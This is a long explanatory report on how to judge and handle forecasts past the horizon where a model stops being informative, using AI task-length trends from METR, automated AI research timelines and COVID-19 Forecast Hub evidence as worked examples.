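# Forecasting past the point where a model stops being informative

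## What it means for a forecasting model to stop being informative

A forecasting model is a rule, usually fitted to past data, for predicting what will happen later. The further ahead it predicts, the less it adds to what one could have predicted without it, and beyond some point it adds nothing. Weather forecasters, economists and epidemiologists have all had to decide what to publish beyond that point. Sometimes an event, such as a financial crisis or a lockdown, also changes the process they are forecasting. People who forecast AI progress may face both problems at once, because one such event, the automation of AI research, could be only a year or two away.

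One example is the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of a set of mostly software tasks takes a human expert. For each AI system, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to that time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the task length at which the curve crosses 50% the system's "50% time horizon". This report uses "task length" instead, because the measure describes how difficult a task is, not how far ahead a forecast reaches.

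The length of tasks that AI systems can finish used to double about every seven months. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months. METR's newest measurements use a set with longer tasks and were published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best systems now finish work that takes an expert about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

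Now extrapolate three years, to late 2029. Thirty-six months hold ten doublings, which multiply the starting value by 1,024. Forty hours become about 41,000, or some twenty years of full-time work for one person. (At the older seven-month pace the answer would be eight or nine months of work.)

The arithmetic is sound, but the conditions behind the trend may change before the three years are up. After one year, the same line has reached only about ten working weeks. Yet Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, AI systems will do the research that drives the trend for about two of the three extrapolated years,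 but the doubling time comes from a period when people still chose the research directions. It is also unclear what the extrapolated number means. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found it unclear what task length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would.

### How to judge a forecast

A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes instead of naming one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest task length at the end of that year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

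The reference forecast is what one would predict without the model. If it rains on 30% of April days in a town, the reference forecast for any April day there is a 30% chance of rain. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) points out that statisticians call someone who always issues this forecast the climatological forecaster, even when the subject isn't climate. A quantity that keeps growing has no useful long-run average, so its reference forecast has to be something like its long-run growth rate. For task length, that might be a doubling every seven months.

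Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Coverage applies the same idea to intervals. If a forecaster issues 200 intervals at the 90% level, about 180 should contain the outcome. If only 140 do, coverage is 70% and the forecaster is overconfident.

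Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is. A 90% interval from 20 to 30 hours is sharper than one from 5 to 100 hours, whatever the outcome. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) distinguishes sharpness, which depends only on the forecast, from calibration, which also depends on the outcomes.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 80% to the actual outcome scores ln 0.8 = −0.22, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.61, so higher (closer to zero) is better. For a continuous quantity, the probability density replaces the probability. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that rain has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = *p*. If the belief is 70%, reporting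 70% scores −0.61 on average, hedging to 50% scores −0.69, and exaggerating to 90% scores −0.76.

### Why calibration is not enough

Two people forecast rain for the same town. Anna forecasts a 30% chance every day. Ben forecasts 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It therefore rains on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of days overall, so both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but someone who already knows how often it rains there learns nothing from Anna's forecasts.

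The log score separates them. Anna averages −0.611 and Ben −0.325, and the difference of 0.286 per day is what Ben's information is worth on this scale. Statisticians can split the average loss (the score with its sign reversed) into three parts:

average loss = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the loss of the reference forecast, here 0.611. Resolution is the gain from telling wet days apart from dry ones, which is 0.286 for Ben and zero for Anna. Miscalibration is zero for both, so only more resolution can improve either score. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives the general result that, among forecasts calibrated in a suitably strict sense, minimising loss is the same as maximising sharpness.

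This supports the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007 and most of the field has adopted. According to *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), not everyone accepts that evaluators need sharpness as a further criterion. This disagreement matters little here because the log score is a "proper" score, and proper scores combine calibration and sharpness in a single number, as *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) explains.

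A forecaster can protect calibration by being vague. Someone who is unsure about 2029 can fall back on a base rate, or give an interval so wide that it can hardly miss, and neither will look bad on a calibration chart. Any comparison of ways to handle the far end of a forecast therefore has to account for what the reader still learns from each.

### Decay and regime change

In forecasting theory, an unknown distribution *G* generates the outcomes, the forecaster issues a distribution *F*, and the ideal forecast has *F* = *G*. This notation makes it easy to distinguish two reasons why a model can stop being informative.

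In gradual decay, *G* spreads out as the forecast date gets further away. Suppose a quantity keeps 80% of its distance from the average each month and then receives a random shock. The best forecast for *h* months ahead is that 0.8^*h* of today's distance will remain, and this forecast accounts for a share 0.8^(2*h*) of the variance. The share is 64% at one month, 26% at three, 11% at five and about 1% at ten. The model still holds at ten months, but today's value is of little use in predicting the outcome, and the forecast is close to the long-run average.

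Weather forecasts become less informative in this way. *Radar Maxima* (2025) covers forecasts of heavy rain at 399 stations through 2024, and measures sharpness by how much the stated probabilities vary. Forecasts that always give the same probability, as Anna's would, have no sharpness. For forecasts that started at noon, sharpness declined with lead time in both the weather model's raw output and the version the researchers had corrected against radar.

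A forecaster cannot get around this by drawing narrower intervals. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* discusses a conjecture that any "sufficiently calibrated" forecaster's forecasts are, on average, at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. It is hard to define how much calibration is sufficient, but in practice it seems right that where *G* is wide, extra sharpness makes forecasts less calibrated. The reference forecast remains sound, so a forecaster who falls back on it loses little.

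In a regime change, a different distribution replaces *G*, and relations fitted to past data no longer hold. In the task-length example, this can cause much larger errors than uncertainty about the doubling time. If the fitted doubling time is uncertain by 0.4 months either way, growth over three years falls between 512-fold and about 2,400-fold, a fivefold range. But if automated research doubles the pace after the first year, the extrapolation is too low by a factor of about 100. If progress stalls after the first year, it is too high by the same factor. An interval based only on uncertainty about the old doubling time would miss both outcomes by a wide margin.

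Whether the reference forecast is a safer replacement for the model depends on which change is coming. Under the speed-up, the old seven-month doubling time gives a forecast that is too low by a factor of nearly 3,000, which is far worse than the model's. It does much better than the model under the stall, where it is too high by a factor of only 3.5.

The trend could either slow down or speed up. Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, which it considers unlikely; efficiency gains compound while people still set the direction of research; or AI systems build their own successors. In a July research note published by METR (2026), two economic modellers of AI progress reviewed the bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to fade. They did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

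It can be hard to tell that a regime has changed even afterwards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but the data covered only about a year before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With so little earlier data, the analysis had little statistical power to detect a change in the trend.

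For a forecaster, the main difference between decay and regime change is that the model's past errors reveal decay but give no warning of a regime change unless the record includes a similar one. Under decay, errors grow with the forecast horizon, and tests for the content horizon (the furthest horizon at which a model still beats the reference forecast) use this growth.

### Four responses, and the trouble with testing them

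Suppose someone asks for the task length in late 2029. A forecaster who doubts the model that far out has four main options.

Truncation means giving no forecast beyond a stated horizon, such as the end of 2027, or giving the 2029 figure only as a forecast that applies if no regime change occurs first. Widening means keeping a single forecast for 2029 and making its intervals wider. The range would have to grow from a factor of five to a factor of about 10,000 to include both the speed-up and the stall above.

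A forecaster can also add branches, for example by putting a 60% probability on automated AI research before 2029, then making one forecast for that case and another for the remaining 40%. Finally, the forecaster can defer the 2029 forecast until a stated date or until specific evidence is available, such as the measurements for the end of 2027.

These options are hard to compare, partly because truncation and deferral can leave no forecast to score. One reasonable fix is to score whatever the reader would have used instead, which will often be the reference forecast. One can then compare the error from withholding a forecast with the error from issuing a bad one.

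Waiting until 2029 to see which forecaster was right would not show who was calibrated. Cotra's 60% interval, for example, ran from 15 to 40 hours. The working week that Faisal reported in November is about 40 hours, right at the interval's upper edge, though it comes from a different set of tasks, for which most of the human times are estimates. If the final figure falls outside the interval, that would be unremarkable, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% intervals miss four times in ten. Cotra had already called the forecast much too conservative by March, which may well be a good reason to revise it, but one forecast cannot establish a habit of overconfidence or caution.

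Surprises that look more damning have the same problem. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given under 4% to a speed-up that large. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives 4% still happen about one time in 25. The outcome does count against the model when compared with a rival that had given it 40%. The rival would have scored better by at least ln 10, or about 2.3, and would deserve more trust afterwards. But this doesn't show whether either forecaster's probabilities match frequencies in general. The outcome was also uncertain. The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,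 and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

It takes many forecasts to judge calibration. Suppose one forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster's contain it only 70% of the time. A success on a single question is almost no evidence of which forecaster made the prediction. Over twenty independent questions, the well-calibrated forecaster's intervals contain at least 17 outcomes about 87% of the time, and the overconfident forecaster's about 11% of the time. These figures depend on the questions being independent. Forecasts of task length for 2027, 2028 and 2029 that all extend the same trend would probably fail together, so they should count as closer to one forecast than three.

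AI forecasting does not yet have the record this requires. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters of human-level AI lack resolved forecasts to check their calibration against. We therefore need evidence from fields where people have forecast the same kinds of quantity many times and then seen the results, such as economics, epidemiology and forecasting tournaments. But Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events, so a long record from stable years is weak evidence of how a method will perform when the process changes. The most useful parts of these records are the periods in which the process did change, and there are far fewer of those.

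## How to find the point where a model stops informing

Five checks can help a forecaster decide how far ahead to trust a model. They draw on different evidence and will usually give different limits, so it seems sensible to use the shortest. The model's record of errors is a good place to start because reading it takes the least judgement.

### Compare the errors with the reference forecast

Suppose a forecaster has predicted the same quantity many times, each time one month ahead, two months ahead and so on. For each forecast horizon *h*, one can compare the model's errors with those of the reference forecast. If the quantity fluctuates around a stable average, the usual summary is

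R²(*h*) = 1 − (variance of the errors at horizon *h*) / (variance of the outcomes)

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the long-run average. The economists Galbraith and Tkacz estimated content horizons for a range of macroeconomic quantities.

In the earlier example of a quantity that drifts back towards its average, the forecast accounted for a share 0.8^(2*h*) of the variance, which follows from the formula. If the quantity has variance *V* and keeps a share φ of its distance from the average each month, the best forecasts *h* months ahead have variance φ^(2*h*)*V* and their errors have the remaining (1 − φ^(2*h*))*V*, so R²(*h*) = φ^(2*h*). If the shocks are normally distributed, the best forecast's log score beats the reference forecast's by −½ ln(1 − φ^(2*h*)) on average. With φ = 0.8, this gain is 0.51 at one month, 0.06 at five and 0.006 at ten.

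The share never reaches zero, so the measured content horizon depends partly on how many past forecasts are available to test. The correlation between forecast and outcome is φ^*h*. With 20 independent forecasts, it must exceed about 0.38 to be distinguished from chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If φ is 0.8, the correlation falls below that threshold after four months. With 80 forecasts, the threshold is about 0.19, and the same model would typically pass at up to seven months.

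Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned the comparison into two formal tests. Both start from the hypothesis that the model is no better than the long-run average at horizon *h*. One compares the mean squared error with the variance of the outcomes. The other regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is reliably above zero. The forecaster runs one of the tests at *h* = 1, 2, and so on until the test fails to reject the hypothesis. The content horizon is the last horizon before that. The tests need only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they also work for human judgement.

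They applied the tests to the average forecasts of professional economists for eight economies between 1996 and 2016, at horizons of up to six quarters. For quarterly GDP growth, the median content horizon was 1.5 quarters on the error comparison and 2 on the regression. For annual inflation, it was three quarters on both. The inflation result is less impressive than it sounds because the annual rate three quarters from now includes the current quarter, so someone who knows the current figure and assumes average inflation afterwards will beat the long-run average. The economists' longer-range forecasts of US inflation in 2016 settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the period's average of 2.27%, so they were in effect using the reference forecast.

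A content horizon is specific to the quantity being forecast and the method used to forecast it. Breitung and Knüppel report that Galbraith and Tkacz found forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth barely informative beyond one quarter, but forecasts of year-on-year growth informative for about four. Advance notice of an event can also extend the horizon. When the Japanese sample included large rises in value-added tax, which governments usually announce well ahead, inflation forecasts stayed informative for at least six quarters.

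A test may also fail only because there were too few forecasts. In one set of simulations, the forecasts were informative one period ahead, but with 50 observations the error comparison detected this in only 50% of samples and the regression in 33%.

Ecologists often set the limit at the point where the error exceeds a tolerance chosen by the user, as *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) describes. For soil temperature in a coupled model of land and atmosphere, the tolerance might be three kelvins, because larger errors make the simulated interaction unstable. The paper also describes a "potential" horizon, which assumes that the model is perfect and measures how quickly runs from slightly different starting points spread apart. This gives an upper bound on the actual horizon, since it leaves out the model's own errors.

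None of these methods can detect a future regime change. Breitung and Knüppel assume a stationary process, roughly one whose average and variability stay the same over time. If two economies have identical records up to today, but one will have a banking crisis next spring, any test that uses only those records must give both the same content horizon. A record that contains an earlier crisis helps a little, because the errors from that crisis count towards the average error. But that average doesn't show how the forecasts would do in the next crisis.

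AI forecasters also have too little data. METR's measurements of task length begin with models from 2019, which allows about seven non-overlapping one-year forecasts but only two three-year ones. Forecasters would also have to test predictions of growth in task length instead of its level, as Breitung and Knüppel recommend for series without a stable average. A weak test might just be possible for one-year forecasts, but a test of three-year forecasts would be close to meaningless.

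### Look for a parameter that the data cannot settle

A model can fit past data well even when its forecast depends on a parameter that those data barely constrain. One can check for this by varying each parameter across the values that fit the data about equally well and seeing how much the forecast changes.

The AI Futures Model, which Lifland and colleagues use to forecast the automation of AI research, has 33 parameters. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether the growth of task length itself speeds up. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa pointed out, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, that this parameter could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. (An automated coder is, roughly, an AI that can take over all of the coding in AI development.)

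A stripped-down example shows why past data leave so much open. Suppose the next doubling of task length takes four months, and each later doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take 4(1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*) months, or simply 4*n* if *d* = 1. Task length grows by these factors:

| Time per doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10% each time (*d* = 1.1) | 2.8 | 6.7 | 31 | 110 |
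| Stays the same (*d* = 1) | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Falls 10% each time (*d* = 0.9) | 2.9 | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |

After six months, the highest and lowest curves differ by about 5%, far too little to detect in measurements of this kind. After one year they differ by a factor of about 1.5, and after three years by a factor of about 36,000. Unless the forecaster can estimate *d* another way, the model stops being informative sometime during the second year.

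Forecasts of a slowdown have the same problem. A logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling *K*, has the formula *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))). Well below the ceiling, this is almost the same as *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), a plain exponential. A forecaster who sees only that part can raise *K*, move the midpoint *t*₀ later, and fit the data just as well. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve to task length partly because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

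Kwa's own response was to build a model with eight parameters that doesn't use task length and rules out growth of the *d* < 1 kind. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in 2032. That date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much improvement it takes to automate more of the work. The model gives a date after 2036 only if both are unfavourable.

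This forecast is more stable, partly because it fixes the disputed parameter by assumption. It therefore works better as a deliberately cautious case than as evidence that the parameter doesn't matter. Kwa describes the inputs as basically educated guesses, and thinks testing the model against earlier data is probably not feasible, because AI did very little of the work before 2025. The same difficulty will affect any model of automated AI research, because the parameters that matter most describe an effect that had barely begun when most of the data was collected.

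### Look for impossible output

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times are 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The curve therefore doubles infinitely many times in 40 months, and task length becomes infinite. A model that produces an impossible value has left out whatever would prevent it, and probably became inaccurate some time before reaching that value.

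In the best-known example, from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three calculated the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

A hyperbola of this kind has the form *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date when it becomes infinite. Its growth rate, 1/(*T* − *t*), rises as *t* approaches *T*. The curve requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 4% by late 2001 and 10% by late 2016. Even single countries have rarely sustained 4% a year without immigration, so a demographer could have ruled out the curve for any year after about 2001.

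The hyperbola goes wrong before it gives an impossible value. Starting from three billion people in 1960, it gives about seven billion for 1999, when the actual figure was six billion, and about 50 billion for November 2022, when the actual figure was eight billion. A forecaster who finds an impossible value should therefore work backwards to the first implausible one and treat its date as the outer limit of the model's useful range.

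Some models of AI research have the same mathematical form. If software capability *A* grows at the rate *cA*^(1+ε), with ε above zero, it becomes infinite after a time 1/(ε*cA*₀^ε), where *A*₀ is its starting level. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which makes the curve infinite after 16.65 months. That figure uses 4.5 months as the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the answer is 19 months. They don't offer either figure as a forecast. Chan and colleagues, whose growth model they start from, also treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

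Li and colleagues show that in their version of the model with delayed feedback, any fixed delay in deployment, however short, removes the infinity. Growth is still faster than exponential, though. If a model reaches infinity on a particular date, that is a good reason to end the forecast earlier, but not to expect slow progress.

### Check the range of the measurements

A forecast can also extend past what anyone can measure. To find where a system's fitted curve crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. If a system succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

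An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put its task length at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. When METR added the result in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, so the uncertainty in the estimate equals about eleven months of progress at four months per doubling.

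METR (2026) had already tried to extend the range in January by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

An analysis METR published in March shows how fragile the estimates had become. The standard estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though this change can only improve the model's record. The estimate fell because the curve no longer had to flatten out to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. The task lengths are uncertain too. Where researchers had to estimate them, about 80% of their estimates were within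 a factor of four of the true length.

The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a model that estimates how difficult each one is for AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured task length has grown exponentially, but their finding makes it risky to assume that a doubling will reflect the same improvement at untested lengths.

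METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more robust than its estimates of the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is four or five months of progress, which would matter in a forecast for next spring but is small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast for 2029. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

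METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues included longer tasks and more open-ended work, and models did less well on the open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Still, the best recent models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose results are hard to verify. This leaves a serious gap in forecasts of automated AI research, which probably requires a good deal of such work.

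Longer tasks also take far more work to time. Timing two experts on each of fifty week-long tasks takes 4,000 hours, and doing the same for year-long tasks takes about 200,000. The extrapolated value for late 2029 was about twenty years of work. Nobody can time a person on a twenty-year task before then, so no one could confirm the number directly even if the trend held. A forecaster who wants to reach 2029 would do better to forecast something people will be able to observe, such as whether an AI company still employs human researchers to choose its experiments.

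### Ask whether the regime has already changed

If the regime has already changed, older data can mislead. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a change by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI capability. One measure was the logarithm of METR's task length, where a straight line means a constant doubling time.

The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Another changed slope at a breakpoint chosen from the data, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The remaining five could curve upwards: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola has the same form as von Foerster's and also reaches infinity at a finite date.

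A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, whether or not it predicts later data well. Epoch AI therefore compared the candidate curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to an early part of the record, starting with at least four or five data points, and measured the errors on later data. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves each time, until it reached the end of the record. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each cutoff.

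On the three measures that showed an acceleration, the pair of separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But on any single measure, several of the curves that bend upwards did about as well. Epoch AI checked this by removing one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the data, and seeing whether the ranking changed. A curve stayed in the top group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

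The tie isn't surprising. As the earlier table shows, curves that later diverge widely can be almost identical over six months, and measurement errors are much larger than the differences between them. Several of the candidates can also take nearly the same shape. For example, a quadratic with very little curvature is nearly a straight line. With so few models in the record, one unusual release can decide which curve ranks first.

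The tied curves give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones for 2029, since separate straight lines imply steady exponential growth while a hyperbola may already have reached infinity. Validating the curves at six months therefore provides almost no evidence about which is right at three years. Epoch AI also chose its candidate curves after reasoning models had appeared, so the success of the separate lines doesn't mean a forecaster in 2024 could have recognised the change as it happened.

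The trend may have changed again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. Much of the comparison period came after reasoning models arrived, so this would mostly be an acceleration on top of the one that Epoch AI found.

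If that is right, the data from before October 2025 describe a slower process, and a forecaster should give them less weight. But only about a year of data would then come from the current regime, which is enough to check a single one-year forecast, and a content-horizon test needs dozens of them.

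## Stopping the forecast at the limit

If the checks suggest that a forecast of task length is worth little after the end of 2027, the simplest response is to stop there. Truncating the forecast can mean ending it on that date, continuing it only for the case where nothing breaks the trend, or replacing the estimate with a bound such as "at least 400 hours". Readers need to know what each option leaves out.

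A forecaster who publishes nothing past a certain date should give the date, the reason for stopping there, and roughly how likely the trend is to break by the later dates readers care about. Readers need the reason because they can safely fall back on the reference forecast if the model's skill decays gradually, but not necessarily if there is a regime change.

A conditional forecast still gives a figure for 2029, much as Lifland and colleagues give a date for a superhuman AI researcher assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecaster should give the probability that the condition fails, and define the condition clearly enough that others can later agree on whether it held. Otherwise, the forecaster can excuse any miss by saying the regime had changed. Even with a good definition, one can score a conditional forecast only when the condition holds, so its track record covers only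 periods when the regime didn't change.

A bound is a weaker claim than an estimate, so it can stay true after some breaks in the trend. METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview was a bound on a measurement, and a forecaster can also give a bound on a future value. A lower bound of 400 hours for late 2029 would hold if the trend continued, if automated research doubled the pace, or even if progress stalled a year from now, but not if it stalled tomorrow. The forecaster should give the probability that the bound is wrong and say what the calculation ignored. Readers can easily mistake a partial range for a complete one. This was a risk with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 range for sea-level rise, which left out rapid changes in ice flow.

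### How much coverage a conditional forecast loses

Suppose a 90% forecast interval contains the outcome 90% of the time when the trend holds. Suppose also that the trend has a 20% chance of breaking, and that every outcome after a break falls outside the interval. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

More generally, if *p* is the probability of a break, *c* is the coverage without one, and *k* is the share of post-break outcomes that happen to fall inside the interval anyway,

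overall coverage = (1 − *p*)*c* + *pk*

In the example, *k* could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall coverage is between 72% and 92%. A reader who knows that *p* is 20% can work out this range without knowing what a break would do. The main reason to publish the probability is that readers can't work out the range from "90%" alone.

Widening the interval to allow for more uncertainty about the unbroken trend doesn't solve the problem. Even if the interval contained every outcome without a break, it would cover only 80% of all outcomes, unless it also contained some that follow a break.

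The loss of coverage also grows with the forecast horizon. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, a nominal 90% interval could have coverage as low as 72% after one year, 58% after two and 46% after three. The forecaster in the first section put a 60% probability on automated AI research before 2029. If their nominal 90% interval ignored that possibility, its coverage could be as low as 36%.

A bound is more reliable if a break would probably go in the safe direction. Suppose a lower bound holds 95% of the time without a break, and there is a 15% chance of a speed-up, a 5% chance of a collapse and an 80% chance of no break. If the bound holds in every speed-up and fails in every collapse, it holds 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.15 = 91% of the time. If the chances of a speed-up and a collapse were swapped, it would hold 81% of the time. The forecaster therefore needs some idea of which way a break would go, but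 not how far.

### What happened to the COVID-19 forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides unusually good evidence on truncation because its organisers collected and published millions of forecasts, then withdrew some. From April 2020, research teams sent in weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of cases and hospital admissions. The Hub combined these into an "ensemble", which for most of the period was the median of the teams' forecasts at each probability level. Its reference forecast, the "baseline", repeated the latest week's figure, with a range based on past week-to-week changes.

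The Hub's main measure of error was the weighted interval score, where lower scores are better. It adds the width of each interval to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. If a 50% interval runs from 40 to 60 and the outcome is 30, the interval scores 20 for its width and 40 for the miss.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks. The average error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. But a simple baseline's error nearly doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1, so the models became more useful by comparison. The number of models that beat the baseline rose from 11 at one week to 19 at four. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2022) similarly found that no team outperformed a different simple benchmark one week ahead, but some did at three and four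 weeks.

The ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths contained the outcome 90% of the time, averaged over the four horizons. These figures don't suggest a content horizon shorter than four weeks. Two teams also forecast deaths in all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Most of the extra error came from forecasts that were too low because they didn't allow enough for another rise in deaths.

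People usually test positive some time before they die, so case counts gave forecasters advance notice of deaths, much as announcements of tax rises gave forecasters advance notice of Japanese inflation. Cases had no comparable early signal, and forecasts of them were much worse. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the Hub's leaders, reported that the ensemble's 95% intervals had about 90% coverage for every outcome one week ahead. At four weeks, coverage was still 88% for deaths but had fallen below 80% for cases.

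The ensemble's case forecasts were on average more accurate than the baseline at all four horizons, so they might well have passed a test for the content horizon. The Hub's leaders still limited them to two weeks on 6 September 2021 and to one week by 27 September. They also limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days.

They did this because the intervals sometimes missed in most states for several weeks in a row, usually when cases were rising or falling quickly and people most needed a forecast. Reich and colleagues adopted an informal rule that a forecast was fit to publish only if coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three consecutive weeks. They said they chose this rule after looking at the results. They also warned that the longer forecasts could look accurate for many months before failing, and wanted to see them perform well in both the rise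 and the fall of another wave before restoring them.

The Hub kept producing the four-week forecasts and stored them separately for research. This seems like good practice for anyone who truncates forecasts, because it takes little effort and lets people check later whether the limit was in the right place.

Shortening the horizon to one week did not make COVID-19 case forecasts reliable during surges. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 9.7 million forecasts and reports that coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, coverage was below 50% even for the ensemble's one-week forecasts for states and territories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it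 posted, as Omicron spread, outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon, including one week.

A shorter horizon protects against gradual decay, but much less against a regime change, which can begin the day after publication. So it would be a mistake to assume that an AI forecast for next year is safe because the fitted trend has usually held for a year.

Withdrawing the forecast also took away useful information. Lopez and colleagues found that the ensemble scored better than the baseline in every phase of the epidemic, including the rises and falls. Someone who replaced the missing forecast with "about the same as last week" would therefore have done worse on average. The argument for withdrawal was that people might trust a 95% interval that could fail for weeks at a time. That is a good reason to stop calling it a 95% interval, but a weaker reason to publish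 no forecast at all.

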